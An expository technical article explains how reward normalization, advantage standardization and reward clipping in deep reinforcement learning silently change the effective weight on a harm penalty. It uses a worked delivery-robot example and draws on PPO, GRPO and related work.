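# How adaptive reward normalization changes the weight on harm in deep reinforcement learning

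## Harm penalties, their weights and the steps that rescale them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Reward normalization rescales the rewards, or quantities computed from them, before the algorithm uses them to adjust the parameters. It is adaptive when the scaling factor comes from statistics that the code keeps updating during training.

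Many reward functions specify only a task. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) cite the argument by Amodei and colleagues (2016) that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about the rest. Their example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands on its shortest path. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the task reward, r. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) considered rewards of the form r − β·d, where d measures how far the environment has moved from a reference state (such as the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing) and β is the weight on that deviation.

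### What a weight of 2 commits the designer to

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building earns a task reward r of 1 for each delivery. Bumping into a bystander adds 1 to the harm penalty h, and each second of blocking someone's way adds 0.1. The designer trains the robot on r − w·h and sets w, the intended harm weight, to 2.

The weight of 2 means that one bump cancels the reward from two deliveries. A shortcut through the lobby that causes one bump therefore raises the total reward if it allows three extra deliveries, lowers it if it allows one, and leaves it unchanged if it allows two. Ten seconds of blocking carry the same penalty as one bump. The designer has also accepted, perhaps unintentionally, that the tenth bump is penalized no more than the first and that enough deliveries can offset any amount of harm.

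This commitment depends only on the ratio between the weights on the two terms. If the designer multiplied the whole expression by 100, the reward would be 100·r − 200·h, but every route would keep its rank, so the best behaviour would stay the same. Multiplying only one term would change the trade-off.

### Caring coefficients

*Be Considerate* has weights of this kind at its centre. Alamdari and colleagues studied an agent that finishes its task and leaves the environment to others, like a student in a shared kitchen. They replaced the agent's own reward r₁ with

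α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F(s′),

where the second term arrives only once, when the agent reaches its final state s′. F estimates how well the others will fare from that state, and γ is a discount factor for later rewards. The two multipliers are the "caring coefficients": α₁ scales what the agent gains for itself, α₂ scales what it leaves behind for others. In one version of F the others' prospects count only up to their level at the start, so that improving them earns nothing and damaging them costs something. That version is a harm penalty in all but notation. If h stands for the expected loss to the others, the formula becomes r₁ − w·h with w = γ·α₂/α₁, up to an overall scale and a constant that every finished episode receives.

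Changing the coefficients changed the agent's behavior. In one gridworld (a small map of squares), three agents walk to an exit and lose a point per step. The second agent owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With α₂ = 0, the first agent tramples the garden. With α₂ = 1, it walks around. With α₂ = 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to walk around too. Keeping the third agent out spares the owner 20 points, so on these numbers the fence should become worthwhile to the first agent somewhere above α₂ = 2.5.

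The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) shows the same step-like response more sharply. Two agents must each build a box, and both need the only key to the factory. Here they act at the same time, and α₂ multiplies the second agent's reward at every step.

| α₂ (with α₁ = 1) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
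| 0 to 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first, and waits | −33 | −25 |

The switching points are also exchange rates between the two agents' points. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so the best policy switches at a weight of 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8, so the other switch is at 1. The weight could vary ninetyfold between those two values without changing the best policy, whereas a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 would leave the second agent locked out. These switching points were calculated by hand for optimal policies on a tiny map. The behavior of a neural network that learns from noisy samples would probably change more gradually. Still, the damage from a shifting weight depends on how close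 the weight is to a switching point, and in a large task the designer seldom knows where those points are.

Too much weight on others can also reduce the agents' average reward. When the agents in the 2022 experiments took turns, this happened once α₂ was high enough for the first agent to haul extra materials to the factory for the second. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) returned to the scheme in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. They suggested a separate coefficient for each person or group, with larger ones for those who are worse off, which would give a designer several ratios to preserve instead of one.

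Alamdari and colleagues note a limitation: different agents may collect rewards at very different scales, and although one could try to correct for this through the caring coefficients, the right values may be hard to find. A coefficient of this kind therefore sets how much others count and also converts their units into the agent's own. Any later step that changes the units of one term will change the trade-off, just as changing the coefficient would.

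### From rewards to a policy update

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts; in deep reinforcement learning it is a network that gives each available action a probability. The return is what the agent collects from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ·R_{t+2} + γ²·R_{t+3} + …,

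with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. A value network, or critic, learns to predict this value. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's prediction for the old state towards a target, which is the new reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the average for that state. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on training robot-control models, gives the standard definition, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and V(s) is the expected return from s. In practice, the code subtracts the critic's prediction from an observed return. A policy-gradient update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion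 to the advantage's size.

Suppose the delivery robot has so far waited for gaps in the lobby crowd, which yields four deliveries over the rest of its shift and no harm, and the critic predicts a return of 4. This time the robot pushes through, makes five deliveries and bumps one person. With a harm weight of 2 and no discounting, the return is 5 − 2·1 = 3 and the advantage is −1, so the update makes pushing through less likely. With a weight of 0.5, the return would have been 4.5 and the advantage +0.5, so the update would have made pushing through more likely.

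### One reward's path through the code

Textbook formulas leave out several steps between the reward and the update. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reconstructs these steps for the official code of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. This section traces the −2 that the robot receives for a bump through them.

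In the version for Atari games, the code first clips each reward, replacing it with its sign (+1, 0 or −1). This step comes from Mnih and colleagues (2015), who wanted to use one learning rate for many games with widely different score sizes. They acknowledged that clipping prevented the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Clipping changes the robot's −2 penalty to −1 and leaves the +1 for a delivery unchanged. In the lobby example, if the bump and the deliveries fall on different steps, clipping alone raises the advantage from −1 to 0.

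The version for simulated robots reverses the order. It first divides each reward by a running scale, the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards, and then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. With a running scale of 4, a bump enters as −0.5 and a delivery as 0.25. Two deliveries still cancel a bump, because the code divides the combined reward by a single number. Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments, offers a similar step as a wrapper, a layer of code between environment and agent. By default, the wrapper updates its statistics throughout training.

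Engineers divide rewards by a running scale to bring them to a size that the networks can handle. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that this scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. It hypothesizes that scaling helps by matching the rewards to the size of the critic's untrained predictions. Engineers then clip the scaled rewards, but an ICLR Blog Track post found no clear evidence that this helps. The clipping range also varies between codebases, and *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) records both ±5 and ±10.

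Next the code builds the critic's targets from the rescaled rewards, and some implementations normalize these targets too. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of such choices, describes how this is usually done. The code tracks the mean and standard deviation of the targets, trains the critic to predict the normalized targets, and converts its outputs back before using them. PopArt, discussed in later sections, also holds the converted predictions steady as the mean and standard deviation change. Normalizing the targets is meant to let the critic learn equally well whatever the size of the returns. In a small test by Hessel and colleagues, an agent without PopArt did rapidly worse as the rewards grew much larger or smaller than 1. When the same agent used PopArt, its performance declined less across several orders of magnitude.

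PPO computes advantages from the returns and the critic's predictions, then standardizes them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It does this separately for each minibatch, the small portion of data used for a single update. The robotics settings split 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches, so the standard deviation is computed from only 64 samples and changes from one update to the next. According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), standardizing is meant to make updates insensitive to how large or sparse a task's rewards are, so that engineers have less tuning to do. It may have little effect on performance, a finding for which ICLR Blog Track cites *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*

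The last step is the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. PPO first scales down any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5, so that one unusual batch doesn't change the networks too much. The gradient then goes to Adam, an optimizer that adjusts step sizes to the recent size of the gradients. Scaling down the gradient preserves the ratio of task to harm within a single update, but it can change that ratio across updates, because a batch containing a rare, violent collision may be scaled down more than a routine one.

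The designer sets the harm weight to 2, but the policy learns from the signal that comes out of the last rescaling step. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the effective harm weight, which is how much task reward, in the original units, one unit of harm cancels in that signal. The effective weight stays at 2 if every step multiplies both terms by the same factor. Clipping does not do this, and some training code rescales task reward and harm separately. Dividing the harm by a running scale of 0.5 while leaving the task reward alone raises the effective weight to 4. Because a running scale changes with the robot's behaviour, the effective weight may be 3 or 10 some thousands of updates later. A change like this, which happens without any edit to the reward function, is called weight drift.

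*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* observes that publications do not always mention the normalization used in their code, so a reader who finds w = 2 in a paper may be unable to tell which weight was used to train the policy.

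## Working out the effective harm weight from where normalization is applied

The effective harm weight is the coefficient on the harm penalty divided by the coefficient on the task reward, both taken from the signal that updates the policy.

Suppose the code divides the delivery robot's task reward by its running scale, s_r, and leaves the harm penalty unscaled. The policy then learns from r/s_r − w·h. Multiplying this expression by s_r gives r − (w·s_r)·h, so one unit of harm cancels w·s_r units of task reward. The same calculation gives the effective weights for the other placements in the table, where s_h is the running scale of the harm penalty and s is the running scale of the combined signal.

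| Where the code normalizes | Signal that updates the policy | Effective harm weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | r − w·h | w |
| Pooled (the combined signal) | (r − w·h)/s | w |
| Task reward only | r/s_r − w·h | w·s_r |
| Harm penalty only | r − w·h/s_h | w/s_h |
| Separate (each term by its own scale) | r/s_r − w·h/s_h | w·s_r/s_h |

These formulas hold whether the code rescales rewards, returns or advantages, because a constant factor on one term scales that term's contribution to the update by the same amount. The effective harm weight depends on whether the code adds the two terms before or after it divides.

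*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for language models that learn from several rewards at once. If the code adds the weighted rewards before normalizing, training maximizes Σ w_k·J_k, where w_k is the weight on reward k and J_k is that reward's average. If the code normalizes each reward first, training maximizes Σ (w_k/σ_k)·J_k, where σ_k is the reward's standard deviation. When the two rewards are the task reward and −h, this second sum matches the last row of the table. The derivation treats the standard deviations as constants, which is reasonable for a single update, but they change over a whole run and the objective changes with them.

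In language-model training, the usual pooled method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to one prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and standardizes the totals within that group. *GDPO* (2026) instead standardizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sum across the batch. That last step divides both terms by the same number, so it does not restore the original weight on harm.

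*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that under pooled normalization an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum. With w = 2, a shift with five deliveries and one bump and a shift with three deliveries and no bump both total 3, so they would get the same advantage in the same group. Under separate normalization they generally would not. *BalCapRL* counts this in favour of separate normalization, which retains more detail about each reward. But if the designer meant a bump to cancel exactly two deliveries, the different advantages are a sign that the weight has changed.

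The calculation also covers schemes that mix the terms after normalizing them, where the effective weight can change sign. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the correlation between normalized rewards before adding them. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the coefficients on the two normalized rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. The policy then learns to lower the second reward, which the designer wanted to raise. In their mathematics runs, the second reward, which was for correct formatting, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If the coefficient on a harm penalty changed sign in the same way, the agent would earn reward for doing harm.

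### The same weight at three stages of training

Suppose the designer sets w = 2 and the scales are standard deviations of the robot's returns over a shift. Early in training, the robot delivers little and bumps into people often, so s_r is 2 and s_h is 4. Midway through training, the scales are 10 and 2. Late in training, when the robot delivers a lot and rarely bumps into anyone, they are 20 and 0.5.

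| Effective harm weight (w = 2) | Early (2, 4) | Midway (10, 2) | Late (20, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task reward only | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Harm penalty only | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate | 1 | 10 | 80 |

At the intended weight, a shortcut that brings five extra deliveries and causes one bump is worth 5 − 2 = 3 deliveries throughout training. Under separate normalization, it is worth 4 early on, −5 midway and −75 late in training. The updates would first train the robot to take the shortcut and later train it not to, although nobody had edited the reward function. Under harm-only normalization, the shortcut stays worthwhile throughout, but its value falls from 4.5 to 1.

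None of the three drifting schemes starts at 2 either. A designer who checks only whether the weight is stable could miss that it was wrong from the first update.

Changes of this size can greatly affect an agent's behaviour. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn safe behaviour from images, includes a test in which PPO treats costs as negative rewards. Cost multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 produced widely different trade-offs between reward and cost. These multipliers span a twentyfold range, narrower than the eightyfold drift in the last row of the table. However, each multiplier stayed fixed during training, so the test does not show what an agent does when the weight changes partway through.

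### Which way the weight moves

When the code normalizes only the task reward, the harm weight rises with s_r. Task returns usually vary more as the agent learns to earn more, so the harm weight usually grows as the agent improves. But s_r measures how much returns vary, not their average, so the weight could fall again if the policy becomes very consistent late in training. For example, a robot that made exactly 30 deliveries on every shift would have a high return but an s_r near zero, and the harm weight would be close to zero too.

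Under harm-only normalization, a safer agent gets a heavier weight on harm. If a shift contains one bump with probability p and otherwise none, the standard deviation of h is √(p(1 − p)). When bumps occur on 1% of shifts, s_h is about 0.1 and the effective weight is about 20. When they occur on 0.01% of shifts, s_h is about 0.01 and the effective weight is about 200.

This process can reinforce itself, because a heavier weight makes the agent more careful, which lowers s_h again. Most code adds a small constant ε to the scale to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the effective weight at w/ε. Olaleye and colleagues use ε = 0.0001, which would allow a weight of 2 to reach 20,000.

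The feedback also works in the other direction. Suppose someone rearranges the office furniture, the trained robot starts bumping into people again, and s_h climbs from 0.5 back to 4. The weight under harm-only normalization falls from 4 to 0.5. The weight under separate normalization, with s_r still at 20, falls from 80 to 10. Each bump loses most of its penalty when bumps become more common. Because a running scale takes time to adjust, the first bumps would still be penalized at the old, higher weight, and the penalty would weaken if the problem continued.

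*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when rare penalties get a heavy weight. It describes a document-reading model whose reward has 34 terms, 12 of them penalties that are zero unless the output contains a particular error. Normalizing each term to the same variance gave these penalties as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. In one training run with this scheme, the model avoided the penalty for excessive formatting by no longer using formatting marks. Its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell. This is a company's account of a single run, and the penalties concerned page layout, but the mechanism is the one in the last row of the table. A robot trained under a similar scheme might avoid bumps by staying in its charging dock.

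The safeguard that Rangapur and colleagues did use moves weights the opposite way. It multiplies the weight on a group of reward terms by a running measure of how much that group varies, within limits, so a group that stops varying can lose up to 70% of its weight. Applied to a harm penalty, this rule would lower the weight as the agent became safer. "Variance-based weighting" can mean either dividing by the variation or multiplying by it, so readers have to check the formula each time.

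*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) provides the nearest experimental parallel to one-sided scaling. It studies agents that reward and penalize one another to encourage cooperation. In one existing method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For the version used in the experiments, the token's value must be at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If the payoffs grow fivefold, this minimum rises to 5.

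Altmann and colleagues ran MATE with a token of 1 while gradually rescaling the game's rewards on four schedules. Cooperation deteriorated significantly in every combination of game and schedule except one, even when the rewards shrank towards zero, which made the token larger than necessary. All the agents learned from normalized returns, but the code normalized them after combining the rewards with the tokens, so normalization couldn't restore the original ratio of token to reward. The parallel with harm weights is imperfect because the experimenters changed the scale deliberately and the agents passed the tokens to each other.

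### Two meanings of "keeping the weight"

A designer who writes w = 2 may mean that one bump should always cancel two deliveries. Preserving the weight then means keeping that exchange rate fixed in the original units. Another designer may mean that harm should influence each update twice as much as the task does, whatever the units. In that case, preserving the weight means keeping each term's share of the update fixed, measured in standardized units.

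One way to compare the shares is to divide the spread of the harm term by the spread of the task term:

relative share of harm = effective harm weight × s_h/s_r.

In the robot example, separate normalization keeps the size of the harm term relative to the task term at 2 throughout training, because the scales cancel, but the exchange rate between harm and task reward changes. Pooled normalization keeps the exchange rate fixed, and the relative size of the harm term falls from 4 early in training to 0.4 midway and 0.05 late.

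No scheme can keep both the effective weight and the relative share of harm constant, because they differ by the factor s_h/s_r, which falls eightyfold in the example, from 2 to 0.025. Schemes that normalize only one signal split this change between the two quantities. Normalizing only the task reward raises the effective weight tenfold and cuts the relative share eightfold, from 8 to 1. Normalizing only the harm raises the weight eightfold and cuts the share tenfold, from 1 to 0.1.

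Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, designed an algorithm that lets the engineer set each objective's share of influence by limiting how far it may move the policy in one update, instead of weighting the rewards. They compared it with fixed weights in a toy problem with three actions and two objectives. At first both methods learned similar policies. When the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the agent with fixed weights switched to the best action for that objective, even when the weights were 0.1 on the first objective and 0.9 on the second. The agent trained with limits on influence kept making the same choices.

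Whether that switch is a mistake depends on why the numbers grew. If someone started recording the same rewards in smaller units, the agent should behave as before, and the fixed weights are now wrong. If the first objective really became 20 times more valuable, the agent should give it priority. A running scale responds the same way in both cases. During training the units normally stay the same, and s_r grows because the robot makes more deliveries. A bump still hurts a bystander just as much, so there is no reason for it to go from counting as much as 1 delivery to counting as much as 80.

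For a harm penalty, the designer normally needs to preserve the exchange rate. The argument for shares is mostly about learning. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that under pooled GRPO the advantage correlates more strongly with the rewards that vary more, so a small but important term may have little influence on an update. Rangapur and colleagues saw this happen with fixed weights. Within ten steps, the formatting term became the largest contributor to the ranking of outputs, the table term's contribution halved, and table scores got worse. In the robot's late stage, harm varies only a twentieth as much as task reward in the pooled signal. Ordinary variation in deliveries could therefore hide the effect of a bump for many updates, and the robot might learn slowly even though the objective would still be right.

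Separate normalization does not fully preserve shares either. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) points out that this method equalizes the rewards only within groups where they vary. If bumps occur in one group out of fifty, the other 49 contribute nothing to the harm signal, so harm has a small share of the batch despite having a full share of that one group.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, controlled harm's share of the policy update more directly. They multiplied the harm gradient by the ratio of the task gradient's length to the harm gradient's length, so both terms had equal influence at a harm weight of 1. Learning then barely changed when they made the task rewards ten times larger or smaller. In an agent whose reward units stay fixed, the same scaling would make the exchange rate between task reward and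 harm vary with that ratio.

### When a common factor is harmless

Pooled normalization keeps every route's rank, just as multiplying the whole reward by 100 did. Stooke and colleagues rely on this when they divide their whole objective by 1 + λ, where λ is a harm weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The division prevents a large λ from causing excessively large updates, and it doesn't change which policy is best.

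Rescaling leaves the harm weight unchanged only if the factor is the same for everything the agent trades off, and a running scale meets this condition only approximately. Suppose the robot bumps into someone when s is 4, and the deliveries that the bump made possible come later, when s has risen to 5. The bump enters the return as −2/4 = −0.5 and each delivery as 1/5 = 0.2, so the bump cancels 2.5 deliveries instead of 2. The error disappears if the code rescales the whole batch with one value of s, and it is small if s changes slowly.

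GRPO computes a new factor for each group. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that all samples in a group share this factor, so the rewards keep their relative weights, but that the factor varies between prompts and during training. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 4 when the robot starts in the crowded lobby and 0.5 when it starts in an empty corridor. Within each group, one bump still cancels two deliveries, but a bump in the lobby counts only an eighth as much as a bump in the corridor.

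If the robot could learn a separate behaviour for each starting point, the group factors would not affect the best policy. But one network controls the robot everywhere, and an update that makes it faster in corridors may also make it less careful in the lobby. The group factors then influence whether training favours speed in corridors or care in the lobby. As a result, the effective weight on harm in crowded places can be low even when every group, examined alone, has a weight of exactly 2.

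The factor must also apply to every term in the objective. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models to be both helpful and harmless, combines a reward and a cost with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model. The method also divides by 1 + λ, so a KL penalty attached to the reward alone would weaken as λ grew. It therefore splits the penalty evenly between the reward and the cost. Together, the two halves have a coefficient of (1 + λ)·β/2 before the division and β/2 after it, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this split, the exchange rate between reward and cost would still have been correct, but the pull towards the reference model would have changed with λ.

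### Why subtracting a mean is different

Standardizing also subtracts a mean, and whether that subtraction is safe depends on where it happens.

Suppose the robot's shift ends once it has delivered four parcels. The careful route takes 20 steps and causes no harm, for a return of 4. The hurried route takes 8 steps and causes one bump, for a return of 4 − 2 = 2. The careful route's return is higher by 2.

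A robot that has always taken the careful route receives an average reward of 4/20 = 0.2 per step. If the code subtracts this mean from the reward at every step, the careful route's return becomes 4 − 20·0.2 = 0 and the hurried route's becomes 2 − 8·0.2 = 0.4, so the hurried route now has the higher return. Calculating the effective harm weight would not reveal the problem, because one bump still cancels two deliveries. The subtraction has added a third term, a penalty of 0.2 for every step. By hurrying, the robot saves 12 steps and avoids 2.4 in step penalties, which is more than the penalty for the bump.

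Designers sometimes add such a per-step penalty on purpose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a standard test in which an agent searches a grid for treasure and the episode ends when it picks one up. Distant treasures are worth more, but each step subtracts 1 point, and the weight on this time penalty determines how far the agent should go. Subtracting a running mean from every reward adds a time penalty that nobody chose and that changes as the mean changes. If the mean is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for each step, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Subtracting the mean from the harm penalty alone also creates a bonus, because −w·(h − μ) equals −w·h + w·μ, so the agent receives w·μ at every step just for continuing.

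When every episode has the same length, the subtraction removes the same total from every route, so their order doesn't change. Altmann and colleagues used fixed episode lengths of 150 or 250 steps in their experiments. They prove that adding a constant to every agent's rewards, or multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, does not affect learning when the code standardizes returns in each round of training. This result may not hold for tasks in which the agent's actions determine when the episode ends.

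Subtracting a baseline in the advantage avoids this problem because the critic's prediction for a state does not depend on which action the agent then takes. The policy-gradient update multiplies the baseline by the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. That gradient averages to zero over the policy's possible actions, since their probabilities must always add up to 1. The baseline therefore reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. In the parcel example, subtracting a baseline of 4 from the two returns gives 0 for the careful route and −2 for the hurried one, the same gap as before.

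The mean that PPO subtracts when it standardizes advantages works in nearly the same way, because the code has already added up the rewards and subtracts the same number from every sample in the minibatch. The sampled actions slightly affect that number, but less so as the minibatch grows. PPO's robotics code does not subtract a mean from the rewards themselves, so it adds no per-step penalty.

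## Checking what reward clipping does to harm

Pooled normalization divides harm and task reward by the same number, so their relative weight stays the same. Clipping afterwards can still change it. A clip with limit c leaves values between −c and c unchanged and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. Because this shrinks only large values, the effective harm weight then depends on how severe the harm is and how large the task reward is.

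### How clipping changes the objective

The rule that replaces each Atari reward with its sign goes back to DQN, a program that learned to play the games with a deep neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied the rule to seven games, only during training.

Other code clips rewards to the range [−1, 1] instead. With a harm weight of 2, the delivery robot gets a penalty of 0.2 for blocking someone's way for one second. Range clipping leaves that penalty unchanged, but the 2013 rule raises it to 1, the same as for a bump. If each step lasts a second, the 2013 rule would count ten seconds of blocking as ten bumps instead of one.

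Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that when most rewards lie outside the clipping range, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but DQN clips both rewards to 1. Their clipped agent valued a ghost no more than a pellet. When they removed the clip and used PopArt to handle the larger values, the agent learned to hunt ghosts.

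Clipping a penalty teaches the agent to cause harm less often but gives it no reason to make the harm less severe. Published scores may not show this. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on clipped rewards but reports their unclipped scores.

### Three orders of operation

Suppose the delivery robot can cause a bump (h = 1), a fall (h = 10) or a serious injury (h = 100), and the harm weight is 2. The robot usually delivers single parcels but sometimes unloads a trolley of 50 at once. The table gives the signal for each event when it occurs alone in a step and the clip is [−1, 1].

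| Order of operations | Bump | Fall | Injury | One parcel | Trolley of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −2 | −20 | −200 | +1 | +50 |
| Clip the sum r − w·h | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Clip each term, then apply the weight | −2 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Clip only the task reward | −2 | −20 | −200 | +1 | +1 |

Clipping either the sum or each term makes the three harms indistinguishable. An injury should cancel 200 single parcels, but it cancels only one if the code clips the sum and two if it clips each term. The effective weight on an injury falls from 2 to 0.01 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

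Clipping only the task reward keeps the three harms distinct and preserves their weight relative to single parcels, but it greatly overstates harm relative to trolleys. One bump cancels two trolleys, or 100 parcels, so the effective weight is 100. Clipping each term overstates a bump by the same amount.

Clipping the sum can also remove the penalty for harm entirely. If the robot unloads a trolley and bumps into someone on the same step, the sum is 48 and the code clips it to 1, the same reward the robot would get for unloading the trolley without bumping into anyone. Any harm up to 24.5 on that step goes unpenalized.

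Language-model training also clips combined rewards. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, adjusts it to encourage exploration, and clips the result to between −3 and 3 so that the adjustment doesn't dominate. If a designer subtracted a harm penalty before that clip, the model would receive −3 whether the penalty was 20 or 200.

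One reason to cap a penalty on purpose is that extreme values make learning harder. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tested this on two balancing and positioning tasks, one with a two-link pendulum and one with a robot arm. It capped the penalty for moving fast at 4 and left the task term unchanged. With five random seeds per setting, the cap restored much of the performance where the uncapped reward had failed, and did not reduce performance where training already worked. But that penalty was for speed, and a designer may not mind treating fast and very fast movement alike. A cap on a harm penalty is harder to accept if it makes the penalty for a serious injury the same as for a fall.

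### A cut-off that moves during training

A fixed clip on unscaled rewards distorts the reward for a given event in the same way throughout training. The event's weight drifts when the code divides rewards by a running scale before clipping them.

The VecNormalize wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, an open-source reinforcement learning library, follows the same steps as PPO's code for simulated robots. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result. The discount factor defaults to 0.99 and the clipping limit to ±10.

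If the wrapper receives the combined reward r − w·h, dividing it by the running scale s preserves the harm weight. But the clip applies after this division, so its cut-off in original units is 10·s. The table shows the effective weight for w = 2, measured against task rewards too small to be clipped.

| Running scale s | Cut-off in original units | Bump (h = 1) | Fall (h = 10) | Injury (h = 100) |
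|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty of 200 for an injury counts as only 20 when s is 2, but as the full 200 when s is 20. If s grows as the robot learns to deliver more, injuries count least early in training, when the robot is probably most likely to cause them.

The scale can also shrink as the robot becomes safer. Leaving deliveries aside, suppose that a share p of the values in the running sum are −200 and the rest are zero. Their standard deviation is 200·√(p(1 − p)), which is about 20 when p is 1% and about 2 when p is 0.01%. With the clip, the penalty for each injury therefore falls from 200 to 20 as injuries become rarer, whereas harm-only normalization without a clip raises it.

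In this simplified case, the clip takes effect whenever p is below about 1%, however large the penalty, because s rises in proportion to w. In practice, variation in deliveries also adds to s, which raises the cut-off and makes the clip less severe.

The cut-off also depends on the library. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* mentions a narrower range of ±5, which would put the cut-off at 5·s. Gymnasium's wrapper scales rewards in the same way but does not clip them, so a designer who moves training code from it to VecNormalize could reduce the weight on severe harm without noticing. According to the Gymnasium wrapper's documentation, the scaling will be incorrect if the policy has changed recently.

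### Results from training without the clip

Hessel and colleagues trained A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, separately on each of 57 Atari games with eight random seeds, using raw rewards, clipped rewards or PopArt. The agent with raw rewards performed very poorly, even though its optimizer and a limit on gradient length gave it some protection against large rewards. Clipping did significantly better than PopArt on the median score across games, but PopArt did much better on several individual games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in poor policies.

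Hessel and colleagues suspect that clipping does more than control the size of updates, because it is a good strategy in many Atari games to collect rewards often. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a supporting example from Time Pilot. Their unclipped agent quickly shot the mothership, which brought many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which scored more in the long run. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also found that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other scaling methods in one comparison.

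These are good reasons to clip Atari scores, but they do not apply to a harm penalty. In many of these games, an agent that scores more often also has a higher total score, but an agent that causes fewer harmful events may still cause more total harm if one of them is a serious injury.

Hessel and colleagues also used 28 simulated control tasks to compare an agent that had all the usual Atari shortcuts, including clipping, with one that had adaptive replacements. The adaptive agent did much better on average. This is weak evidence against clipping because rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping to [−1, 1] does not change any individual reward. The difference probably came mostly from other components, such as how many times the agent repeated each action.

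Removing the clip seems to matter less in some language-model training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five clipping ranges with no clipping, using one small model and one set of school mathematics problems. The model's first answer was correct 52% to 58% of the time across these settings, and 58% of the time without clipping. None of these experiments included a harm penalty, so they show how clipping affects task performance, but not how it affects the trade-off with harm.

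### Target compression

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, replaced clipping with a function that shrinks large values gradually:

f(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01·z.

The code uses the inverse of f to convert the critic's prediction for the next state back to original units. It then combines this value with the reward and applies f to the result, which becomes the critic's target. Dann and Thangarajah call this target compression in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and describe it as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. Other agents that use it include the one in *Agent57* (2020).

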